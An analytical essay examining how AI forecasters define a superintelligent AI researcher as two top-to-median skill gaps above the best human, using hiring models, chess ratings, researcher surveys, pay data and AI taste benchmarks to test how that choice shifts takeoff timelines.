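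Measuring up from the median avoids the bottom of the distribution, which the hiring cutoff distorts most. A gap between the worst and best researchers would depend heavily on the occasional hiring mistake. But the cutoff also raises the median, which shrinks the gap between the median and the top.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, their research taste is lognormally distributed, and the best applicant has 3.7 times the taste of the median applicant. The table shows how the SIAR milestone changes if the company hires all of them, the best 500, or the best 100.

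| Company hires | Top-to-median ratio among staff | SIAR relative to the top, April version | SIAR relative to the top, December version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 3.7 | 14 times | 14 times |
| The best 500 | 2.8 | 8 times | 11 times |
| The best 100 | 1.8 | 3 times | 6 times |

The best researcher is the same person in every row, but a more selective company has an easier milestone. If everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher, the April gap would be zero and a SAR would already be a SIAR.

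The December version falls less than the April version because it uses percentiles instead of the ratio. The two versions disagree here because the taste of the people hired isn't lognormal, even though the applicants' taste is. The December model's simulations assume a lognormal distribution anyway, so they would give the lower figures in the April column.

### The company or the whole field

For artificial superintelligence (ASI), Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the best human professional with the median professional in the whole field instead of at one company. This would make the gap much wider in AI research. They guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times.

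If the company's best researcher is also the best in the world, the ratio of top to median across the whole field is at least 3.25 × 3 = 9.75. A SIAR defined by the field-wide gap would then be about 95 times as good as the top researcher, instead of 10.6 times. If the two medians differ by a factor of 10 rather than 3, the SIAR would be about 1,060 times as good.

The change of population also accounts for much of the forecast distance between a SIAR and an ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this distance in jumps, where one jump is the distance from a SAR to a SIAR. They first estimate it at 1.25 jumps, with about 0.5 for extending the AI's superiority from AI research to every other cognitive task and 0.75 for measuring the AI against the whole field.

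With their formula and central values, human researchers would need about 17 years to cross half a jump but about 59 years to cross 1.25 jumps. They later raise the estimate to 1.5 jumps, and their simulation gives a median of 95 years. Most of this long interval comes from the wider gap in the definition, though a reader could easily take it as a sign that skill at AI research transfers poorly to other fields.

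Widening the population further, to everyone in the world, would make the measure useless. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the average person basically couldn't do AI research. If the median person's work is worth nothing, the ratio between the best researcher and the median has no finite value.

### The population of SAT takers

The December version of ASI solves this problem by defining the "median professional" in a job as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, if all of them had received professional training for that job. It does not use the median of the people who actually do the job.

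The AI Futures Project explains that without a standard population, the requirement for ASI could differ greatly between professions, depending on their size and how competent their members are. Brain surgeons have passed through many stages of selection, so the gap between the median and the best may be small. An occupation that takes almost anyone, such as telephone sales, may have a much wider gap. An AI might then count as superintelligent at surgery with a smaller advantage over the best human than it would need in telephone sales.

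The remedy standardises only the lower end of the gap. The upper end is the best human, and how good that person is depends on how many people have seriously tried the job. If ability follows the same bell curve in two fields, the best person in a field of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best in a field of a million about 4.9. An ASI would then need to be about 7.5 standard deviations above the median in the small field and 14.6 in the large one. The imagined group of millions of trained SAT takers would standardise both ends only if the best human also came from it.

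The AI Futures Project doesn't say why the SIAR keeps the company's own researchers as its population. One likely reason is that a SIAR covers only one kind of work, so there are no differences between professions to even out, as there are for ASI, which has to cover almost every remote job. The company's researchers are the people whose work the AI takes over, so forecasting how much faster research would go requires comparing the AI with them. The company's top researcher also already defines the SAR.

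An experienced researcher can make a reasonable guess about how the company's best and median staff compare, but nobody knows how good the median SAT taker would be at AI research after years of training. Defining a SIAR relative to the median SAT taker would set the same standard at every company, but that standard would be much harder to estimate.

### A chess example

Chess is useful for testing this kind of definition because its players have numerical ratings and AI passed the best human long ago. Its Elo ratings are also on a log scale. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as their opponent, and one with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much.

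*Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* gives chess ratings of 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best programs. Grandmasters are the closest equivalent to researchers at a leading AI company, since both groups have passed a demanding selection. A player must reach a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, so 2500 can serve as a rough figure for the median grandmaster.

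The gap between the median grandmaster and the best human is then 2837 − 2500 = 337 points. A rating two such gaps above the best human's is 2837 + 2 × 337 = 3511, which today's best engines exceed by 189 points.

If we use the average serious player in place of the median rated player, the gap is 1,337 points and the milestone is 5511. The engines are more than 1,800 points below it.

| Lower point | Rating | Gap to the best human | Milestone | Engines at 3700 |
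|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median grandmaster (assumed) | 2500 | 337 | 3511 | Pass by 189 |
| Strong club player | 1800 | 1,037 | 4911 | Miss by 1,211 |
| Average serious player | 1500 | 1,337 | 5511 | Miss by 1,811 |

The engines are 863 points above the best human in every row. That is 2.6 times the gap between the best human and a grandmaster, but only 0.65 times the gap between the best human and an average serious player. By the stricter second standard, even an engine that scored 99% against the world's best player would be far from superintelligent at chess.

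An Elo rating of 5511 may be impossible to reach. A perfect player can't improve, and opponents who make few mistakes may draw against it. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued over whether Elo ratings have a ceiling.

The grandmaster result is also sensitive to the ratings used for the median grandmaster, the best human and the engines. Grandmasters keep the title for life, and many have since fallen below 2500. If the median is 2400, the milestone rises to 3711 and the engines just miss it. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* uses Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 and puts the best engines above 3600. With Carlsen's peak and a median of 2500, the milestone is 3646, which an engine at 3600 would miss.

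A more basic problem with comparing the engines' ratings with people's is that human ratings come from games between people, while engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, often on different hardware and with different time limits. Elo predicts results only from the differences between players' ratings, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines. Only games between engines and people could show where the engines belong on the human scale, and the best engines rarely play people in rated games. An error of 200 points would reverse the result for grandmasters, but not for average players.

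## How large the gap is: surveys, pay and tests

By most estimates, the top researcher at a leading AI company is 3 to 6 times better than the median one. These estimates rest largely on opinion, and the two main surveys had eight and twelve respondents. Pay and publication records suggest bigger gaps, but luck and competition for talent inflate both. A test from October 2026 compares AIs with human experts at designing experiments, but it doesn't give a figure for the gap between the experts.

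### The survey of eight researchers

The ratios of 6.25 for overall research ability and 3.25 for research taste are the median answers from a survey Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two forecasters had guessed 4 for the overall ratio before they saw the results.

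If the two figures are compatible, everything besides choosing experiments contributes a factor of about 1.9 (6.25/3.25). Research taste then accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap on a log scale. The respondents apparently thought the best researchers stand out more for choosing experiments well than for carrying them out.

With only eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so asking one or two different friends could have moved it a lot. Friends of two people who forecast a fast takeoff may also share some of their views about how much talent matters. The respondents knew both typical and outstanding researchers, but none had worked at a company staffed entirely by either.

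Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge wide uncertainty about the size of the gap. They think that replacing the company's actual staff with a staff of its best researchers would provide half of the total speedup. They estimate this half at 2.5 times, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 5. Half of the speedup on a log scale is its square root, so squaring their interval gives about 1.6 to 25 for the whole gap. A SIAR would then be between 2.4 and 625 times as good as the top researcher.

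### How much the best people already contribute

The figure of 2.5 implies that a real company already makes progress 2.5 times as fast as one where everyone is at the median, which is a strong assumption.

Simple averaging would give a much smaller difference. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, the value of their work is lognormally distributed, and the best one is 6.25 times as good as the median. The average researcher is then only about 1.2 times as good as the median, because so few researchers are excellent. If the company's pace depended on this average, raising everyone to the level of the best would make it 5.2 times as fast, instead of 2.5.

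The lower figure makes sense if a few excellent people already determine much of the company's progress, for example by deciding what everyone else works on. Making the rest of the staff equally good would then add less.

This distinction came up when Tom Davidson used the survey to check his takeoff model. His parameters implied that a tenfold increase in effective compute would make AI researchers good enough to speed up progress by a factor of about 4. He combined the survey with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to get from a weaker human expert to a better one. He first used the figure of 2.5 and got a speedup of only 1.5 times for each tenfold increase.

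Another participant pointed out that Davidson should have used 6.25, because when a company replaces one AI model with a better one, every AI researcher improves at once. The right comparison is therefore between an all-median workforce and an all-top one. Davidson agreed, and his result rose to 2.2 times. That was still well below 4, and he thought he might have given too much weight to the benefits of smarter researchers.

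Davidson also saw a reason why the survey might understate those benefits. An AI smarter than every human could find ideas that are easy for it but that nobody has used up, because they were nearly impossible for anyone before it. The very best human should already have a little of this advantage, so he guessed that people might have predicted a similar speedup if the survey had compared the best researcher with the tenth best.

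That guess conflicts sharply with a lognormal distribution. In a company of 1,000, the tenth-best researcher is at about the 99th percentile, and if the best researcher is 6.25 times as good as the median, the best would be only about 1.6 times as good as the tenth best. The two answers together would also imply that the tenth best is no better than the median, since the best would be 6.25 times as good as both. People who gave both answers would probably just mean that the best researcher is much better than whoever they were asked about. Nobody has run this version of the survey, but it would be a cheap way to find out how literally to take the original figure.

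### From a company's pace to one researcher's labour

The survey's ratios describe a whole company's pace, but Kokotajlo and Lifland treat them as ratios in the value of labour. Whether this is reasonable depends on what makes the best researchers better.

They estimate that making everyone at the company 30 times as fast speeds up research only about 7 times. Suppose better researchers faced the same limit as faster ones, and the pace of research rose as a fixed power of the value of labour. A company moving 6.25 times as fast would then need labour worth about 25 times as much, and the taste figure of 3.25 would require labour worth about 8 times as much.

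But this limit doesn't apply to taste in the same way, because better taste makes each experiment more valuable. If doubling the value of every experiment doubles the pace of research, 3.25 needs no correction. The correction matters mainly for engineering and other work where the best people's advantage is finishing sooner. So 3.25 is a safer estimate of the gap in taste than 6.25 is of the gap in overall research ability.

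Asking about a whole company could also hide some of the difference between individuals. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently. Researchers of the same quality increasingly find what others have already found, so the value of each additional researcher falls exponentially. In such a model, the first brilliant researcher a company hires could be worth far more than 6.25 median ones, even though a company full of brilliant researchers would work only 6.25 times as fast.

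### The survey of twelve

The later survey of 12 people compared how much taste rises per standard deviation near the top of a company and across the whole upper half. The ratios were close to 1, as the lognormal assumption predicts, but they support that assumption only to the extent that other distributions would predict different ratios.

The table shows the ratio each type of distribution would produce if the top researcher had 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. It expresses taste per standard deviation as a multiplier, such as 1.5 times.

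| | 1,000 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bell curve | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Lognormal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Power law | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| Median survey answer | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The answers are closest to the lognormal distribution in both columns, which supports the AI Futures Project's assumption. They also count against Davidson's idea that the benefits of being better increase steeply near the top, at least from the 90th percentile up.

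The support is weak because the distributions differ little within this range. In a company of 1,000, the researcher at the 90th percentile would have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste under the power law, 1.7 times under the lognormal and 2.1 times under the bell curve. People probably cannot judge a colleague's research taste precisely enough to tell these apart. A median of 12 answers can also obscure wide disagreement among them.

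The December 2025 model's standard ratio of 3.7 is slightly above the survey figure of 3.25 for taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Any value for this ratio has to be partly a guess because the surveys are so small.

### What pay shows

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences as a reason to think the gap is large. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the most sought-after researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. If their work were also ten times as valuable, a SIAR would have to be 100 times as good as the top researcher.

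But small differences in skill can produce very large differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a big market and several slightly worse people can't replace one better person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. The effect is much weaker in jobs that serve one client at a time. Epoch AI calculates from American wage data that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

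AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model reaches all of its users, and hiring more researchers can't easily make up for having worse ones when computing power is scarce. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because the company can still run only ten experiments and would still learn from only two. The superstar could therefore be worth an enormous salary despite being only 1.5 times as good.

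Even 1.5 times may be more than is needed to explain the salaries. Suppose a company is choosing someone to direct experiments that cost $1 billion a year. If the best candidate would get 3% more value from them than the next best, the company could pay that candidate an extra $30 million a year and break even. That is about what the highest-paid researchers earn, even though the two candidates differ only slightly in skill.

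Several other things push up pay at the top. AI companies believe they are in a race for an immense prize, so they may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Very high pay is therefore compatible with a top-to-median ratio of 10 or one close to 1.

### Older studies of scientists and programmers

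In 1926, the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². If this rule held exactly, about 61% of authors would publish a single paper, and the most productive of 1,000 authors would publish about 600.

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that publication rates within research laboratories were roughly lognormal. His explanation was that publishing a paper depends on many abilities whose effects multiply. People now give the same explanation for a lognormal distribution of AI researchers' ability.

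The most famous number for programmers comes from a 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant. The slowest of 12 experienced programmers took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. Critics later objected that this compared people who could work interactively with people who had to submit their programs and wait for the output. It also compared the best with the worst, so we can infer little from it about the gap between the best and the median.

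None of these numbers can replace the surveys. Paper counts give a minor result the same weight as a major discovery, and many of Lotka's authors published once and left science. Debugging speed has even less to do with choosing good experiments.

Measures of output also mix skill with luck. If 1,000 researchers with exactly the same taste each try ten ideas, and each idea has a 20% chance of success, the median researcher will have two successes, but the luckiest will probably have six or seven. The "top" researcher then looks 3 to 3.5 times as good as the median one, which is close to the survey's figure for taste, even though their taste is identical. Colleagues can correct for this if they know how someone reasons, or if the person has succeeded many times. To the extent that they judge by a few famous successes, they will overestimate the gap.

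### Testing AIs against experts

Testing people and AIs on the same problems avoids much of this difficulty. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and gave them eight AI research tasks, such as selecting text in nine languages to train a small language model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the design of the test.

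The person or AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. All participants used the same coding agent, so programming ability shouldn't have affected the scores much. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing someone needed to reach a given result. If an expert reached a score after 20 hours and an AI reached it after 10, the AI had twice the expert's taste. Their baseline was the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the AIs, with 2.3 times the baseline's efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

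To express this lead in top-to-median gaps, we also need to know how much better the best expert was than the median expert. Jaffe and Sherburn plot the median human's progress and mention large variation between people, but they don't give a number for the median human's efficiency. The table shows how the result would depend on it.

| Best expert's efficiency relative to the median | Opus 5.5's lead over the best expert, in gaps | Range from the confidence interval |
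|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.6 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| 3.7 times | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 6.25 times | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

A SIAR needs a lead of two gaps. If the experts were nearly equal, Opus 5.5 would already have met that standard on this test. If they differed as much as the surveys suggest, the model was about a quarter to a third of the way there.

The best expert on each task was the best of about three people, not the best researcher at a company, because there were only 24 human attempts at eight tasks. The best of three people is usually only 0.85 standard deviations above the median, which under the December model's assumptions means about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.3 times the median researcher's taste, slightly less than the top researcher's 3.7 and far below the 50 required of a SIAR. The confidence interval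 is 1.6 to 6.3 times, so the test can't establish whether Opus 5.5 is better than a company's top researcher even at this type of work.

This calculation assumes that the experts are typical researchers at a leading company, and it leaves out luck in single attempts. But it is still a better guide than the raw figure of 2.3, which readers could easily mistake for a lead over the best humans in the field.

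The AIs' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Closing the gap, from 3.3 to 50 times the median, would take about four more doublings, or a year at the recent pace. Given the uncertainty in the trend, it could take between 7 and 20 months.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a forecast. The tasks had clear scores and needed only one chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so the test did not measure the part of research taste involved in deciding what to work on. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human baseline, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. That baseline came from attempts where the experts could see their scores, so the model's true disadvantage may be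 smaller.

Another AI compared 540 of the AIs' submissions with the existing literature and judged that none contained a truly new component. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so we may learn little from the test about the rare, original ideas for which top researchers are famous. However, the average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human. Spending as much on the AI as on the experts might have improved its results considerably.

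The size of Opus 5.5's lead also depends on the measure. It matched the experts with less than half as much computing, but its final results were only 1.14 times as good, measured by improvement over a deliberately weak solution. By that second measure, AI performance had doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear recent acceleration. The computing measure is closer to the AI Futures Project's idea of taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments. But if finding a much better solution matters more than finding an equally good one sooner, Opus 5.5's advantage was small.

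### Judging research ideas

The ability to choose research problems is harder to test because there may be no result to check for years. *TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses researchers' opinions instead. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 AI-written research proposals. The benchmark tests whether other AIs can predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

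Initially, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they discussed their ratings in pairs and only judgements they felt strongly confident in were kept. For the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a large difference between the two scores. They estimated that an experienced researcher would give the expected answer for these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI, Anthropic's Fable 5, gave it 60% of the time, and most of the other AIs did no better than chance.

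Anthropic explains that the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree because the right answer is otherwise unclear. This is sensible for testing AIs, but it removes the cases where an exceptional researcher might see something that others miss. An outstanding researcher who disagreed with the majority and later turned out to be right would get a low score.

The initial disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about the surveys. If experienced researchers can't agree on which proposals are good, they may find it hard to recognise a colleague's good taste before seeing results, which depend partly on luck. But the conditions were unfavourable. A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. People who have worked together for years have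 much more evidence of each other's taste.

Similar disagreement appears outside AI. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to guess, from short descriptions of management studies, which of four tiers of journal had published each one. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and individual raters hardly agreed with each other. A small AI model trained on past publication decisions was right 59.2% of the time. Journal prestige is a poor measure of an idea's value, but the result suggests that even senior people's judgement of untested ideas is noisy, which leaves room for an AI to do better.

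Current AIs are weak at coming up with research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six language models with what human research communities went on to publish. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the communities' ideas. They often picked the same broad tasks and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approach. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AIs also rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success.

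An AI can therefore be better than a good human expert at one part of research taste and much worse at another. A single top-to-median ratio does not show this, and the ratio may differ between the parts. The survey figure of 3.25 is for choosing experiments, so it is closest to what Jaffe and Sherburn tested. The gap between median and top researchers in choosing problems could be much larger or smaller, and none of these tests measures it.

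## Where the multiple of two comes from and what it changes

Surveys and tests can narrow down the size of the top-to-median gap, but the number of gaps between the top researcher and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is a choice. The AI Futures Project chose two without explaining why. Choosing one or three instead would mainly change which point in AI development is labeled SIAR, and would barely change the project's forecasts of that development.

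### No stated reason for two

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a multiple of two to give "vastly better" a definite meaning. They defend the log scale but don't argue for two over one, one and a half or three. The AI Futures Project kept the multiple in its December 2025 version, again without an argument. Both versions also use it to define ASI, so it seems to be the group's general convention for "far above the best human".

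A partial argument for the multiple of two is that a milestone at one gap would still describe an extraordinarily gifted person. On the December scale, an AI one gap above the top researcher would be 6.2 standard deviations above the median. About one person in 3 billion drawn from the same distribution as a company's present staff would reach that level, so if the company could hire eight billion such people, it could expect two or three of them to be that good. At two gaps the odds are about one in 10²⁰, and no realistic number of people would include anyone so good.

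But this only shows that the multiple should be somewhat more than one. At one and a half gaps the odds are already about one in 180 trillion, and far fewer than 180 trillion people have ever lived.

A multiple of two also gives a convenient result. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey figure of 3.25 for research taste, a SIAR is about ten times as good as the top researcher. A multiple of one would make it 3.25 times as good, a difference that already exists between ordinary colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland loosely compare a SIAR to the best human one might find on a thousand or a million Earths, but they don't give that as the reason for two either.

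Larger multiples would also fit their assumptions. They guess that AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments, which is almost six gaps if each gap is a factor of 3.25.

### The multiple in the April formulas

The multiple, *k*, enters the April 2025 forecast in two places. One is the time that people would need to get from a SAR to a SIAR without AI help. Let *S*₀ be the years of research that people have put in by the time AI matches the median researcher, and *S* the years they have put in by the time of a SAR. Crossing one gap multiplies total effort by *S*/*S*₀, so crossing *k* more gaps multiplies it by (*S*/*S*₀)^*k*. Subtracting the effort already spent gives

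human-only time = *S* × (*S*/*S*₀)^*k* − *S*.

With the central values of 10 and 15 years, each gap multiplies total effort by 1.5. Humans alone would take 7.5 years for one gap, 19 for two and 36 for three.

The formula holds the returns to research effort constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in a footnote that these returns should fall over time, but they expect the effect to be small over short periods. The assumption becomes less safe as *k* increases, because a larger multiple extends it further beyond anything people have observed.

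The other place is the progress multiplier. A SAR speeds up software progress 25 times, and each further gap multiplies this by 3.25:

progress multiplier = 25 × 3.25^*k*.

This gives 81 for one gap, 264 for two (which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 250) and 858 for three.

### From research years to calendar time

Their simulation combines the two formulas. It starts with a multiplier of 25 and raises it exponentially to the SIAR's value as the research gets done. If the human-only time is *T* and the multiplier rises from *m* to *n*, the calendar time is

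(*T*/*m*) × (1 − *m*/*n*) / ln(*n*/*m*).

For a *T* of 18.75 years and a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, this calculation gives 0.29 years, which matches the forecast's median of 0.3. It also reproduces the forecast's median of 0.16 years from SIAR to ASI, so it is a reasonable way to try other multiples. The table uses the April formulas for the time and speed columns and the December scale for the last two.

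| Multiple | Human-only time after SAR | Progress multiplier | Calendar time after SAR | Standard deviations above the median | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 years | 81 | 2.1 months | 6.2 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 2 | 19 years | 264 | 3.5 months | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 36 years | 858 | 4.7 months | 12.4 | 1 in 5 × 10³⁴ |

Going from one gap to three makes the required level of skill more than 10²⁵ times rarer and nearly quintuples the human-only time. But it adds less than three months to the calendar time, because the AIs are speeding up research so much by then.

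Each gap takes 46% as long as the one before, because it requires 1.5 times as much research but the research starts out 3.25 times as fast (1.5/3.25 = 0.46). The first gap above a SAR takes 2.1 months, the second about one month and the third about two weeks.

The first two gaps add up to 3.1 months, slightly less than the 3.5 in the table. The difference comes from how the simulation fills in the multiplier between milestones. After the first 7.5 years' worth of research, the simulation puts the multiplier at 64 if the next milestone after a SAR is two gaps away, but at 81 if there is a milestone at one gap. Where the forecasters put their milestones therefore slightly affects the predicted pace of progress, though in the central case it changes the arrival of a SIAR by less than two weeks.

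The choice of multiple matters more if progress is slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the human-only time from an automated median researcher to a SAR runs from 1 to 25 years. At 25 years, each gap multiplies total effort by 3.5, slightly more than the 3.25-fold gain in speed. Each gap then takes more than two years, and a little longer than the one before, so defining a SIAR by three gaps instead of two would postpone it by more than two years.

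This uncertainty about the gap between median and top researchers is much larger than the effect of the multiple. The table applies the formula to both ends of the interval.

| Multiple | Human-only time after SAR if the first gap takes 1 year | If it takes 5 years | If it takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 years | 7.5 years | 88 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 19 years | 394 years |
| 3 | 3.6 years | 36 years | 1,466 years |

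The choice of ratio matters about as much as the multiple. Using the survey's 6.25 for overall research ability instead of 3.25 for taste has the same effect on the progress multiplier as raising *k* from 2 to 3.1.

### The published forecast and its critics

If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates are July 2027 for a SAR and November 2027 for a SIAR. Their 80% interval for the time from SAR to SIAR is 0.04 to 56 years.

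The upper figure of 56 years is probably a misprint. Their 80% interval for the date of a SIAR ends in 2034. If a tenth of the simulations took 56 years or more to get from SAR to SIAR, the interval would extend to at least 2083. The calendar-time formula also converts their upper estimate of 380 human-only years into about 6 calendar years, so they may have meant 5.6.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Three of them estimated how long the step from SAR to SIAR would take, assuming a SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined forecast was one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's median, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.1 years.

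The FutureSearch forecasters thought a SIAR was closer in terms of research, putting the human-only time at 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. Dividing each human-only time by the calendar time gives a rough average speedup of 12 for FutureSearch and 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their disagreement was about how much AI would accelerate research, and a different multiple wouldn't resolve it. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's other central values, *k* would have to be more than six for the step to take a year.

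A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which is one reason to expect a longer delay. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added this training time to their forecasting model, which reduced the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. To account for steps that the forecasting model might leave out, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.

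Training time also makes small differences in *k* harder to observe. If two milestones are only a month apart in theory but a new model takes three months to train, the same model might pass both. People would see a single jump from below a SAR to above a SIAR, whether the definition used one gap or two.

### Jumps from SIAR to ASI

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance from SIAR to ASI in jumps, each equal to two top-to-median gaps. Their median estimate is 1.5 jumps, or three gaps, which puts ASI five gaps above a SAR in terms of the research required.

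They had raised this estimate from 1.25 jumps because they expected the returns to research effort to change. They wrote that the returns would be "increasing", but only falling returns would make the distance longer, and they refer to falling returns when they estimate the speedup from ASI. In that estimate, 1.25 jumps would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18, but they reduce this to 8 and get a progress multiplier of about 2,000.

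Their median human-only time from SIAR to ASI is 95 years, five times as long as from SAR to SIAR, but the calendar time is only about two months. Their 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They think the upper end is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software improvements alone would slow down dramatically before ASI.

Because a jump consists of *k* gaps, changing *k* can accidentally move the threshold for ASI too. With the central values and 1.5 jumps, people would need about 99 years to get from a SAR to ASI. If a forecaster redefined a SIAR as one gap above the top researcher but still put ASI 1.5 jumps further on, the time would fall to 26 years, and with three gaps it would rise to about 300 years.

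These changes wouldn't reflect any new belief about ASI, so the forecaster would have to adjust the number of jumps to keep ASI in the same place. ASI is five gaps above a SAR, so it would be four jumps above a SIAR defined by one gap, or two thirds of a jump above a SIAR defined by three gaps.

The ASI definition has its own multiple of two. Changing it would make ASI easier or harder to reach, and the forecast's method doesn't require the two multiples to be equal.

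The uncertainty in the number of jumps is also far larger than the arbitrariness in the choice of *k*. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval is 0.3 to 7.5 jumps, or 0.6 to 15 gaps.

### The distance to TED-AI

The December 2025 model also measures the distance from a SAR to TED-AI in top-to-median gaps. Here the number of gaps is an estimate that could be wrong, because TED-AI is defined independently, by the jobs it could do. According to the AI Futures Project, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States today if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It would only have to be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

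This definition does not determine how good a TED-AI would be at AI research, so the forecasters have to guess how much further an AI's research taste will have risen by the time it can also do the work of lawyers, accountants and designers. The median simulation takes about five years to get from an automated coder to ASI, and this guess is one of several parameters that can stretch that to more than six and a half years.

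The size of the effect follows from the model's central values in December 2025. The gap between top and median researchers was a ratio of 3.7, or 1.89 doublings of research taste. Taste doubled 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, so crossing one gap took 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or about 195 times as much.

| Gaps above a SAR | Increase in effective compute | Position relative to a SIAR |
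|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 times | Halfway there |
| 2 | 38,000 times | Level with it |
| 3 | 7 million times | One gap beyond it |

The model also slows the gains as AIs approach an assumed upper limit on research taste, so its own figures would be somewhat higher.

Under the standard definition, TED-AI arrives before a SIAR if it is one gap above a SAR, and after a SIAR if it is three gaps above. Redefining a SIAR could reverse that order even if the AIs and their dates stayed the same. A claim that AI will be superintelligent at research before it can do most office work therefore depends partly on how many gaps the speaker requires for superintelligence.

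A more basic objection is that extra research skill may not lead to general ability. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for treating the move from SAR to TED-AI as just another milestone in AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that it will depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. An AI might also match the best researcher but remain much worse than people at a skill that most AI research doesn't require, such as vision.

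If those obstacles are serious, multiples of the gap in research taste are a poor measure of the distance. An AI ten times better at choosing experiments might still have to wait for data on how surgeons or engineers do their jobs. It might instead find ways to need less data, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume when they expect many research skills to transfer to other fields.

Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. There is a stronger case that METR's finding is not evidence about how far TED-AI is beyond a SAR. The finding, that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, concerns AI research, so it is evidence about when a SAR will arrive. The forecasters' 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on both that date and the distance from a SAR to TED-AI.

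### Dating a SAR on the same scale

The December scale also makes it simple to forecast when AI will match the top researcher, who is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. If AIs are now *s* standard deviations above the median and gain *v* a year, a SAR will arrive in (3.09 − *s*)/*v* years.

The straight-line forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. The line is straight in standard deviations, so taste itself grows exponentially. They assumed that the recent pace would continue and that further automation wouldn't increase it.

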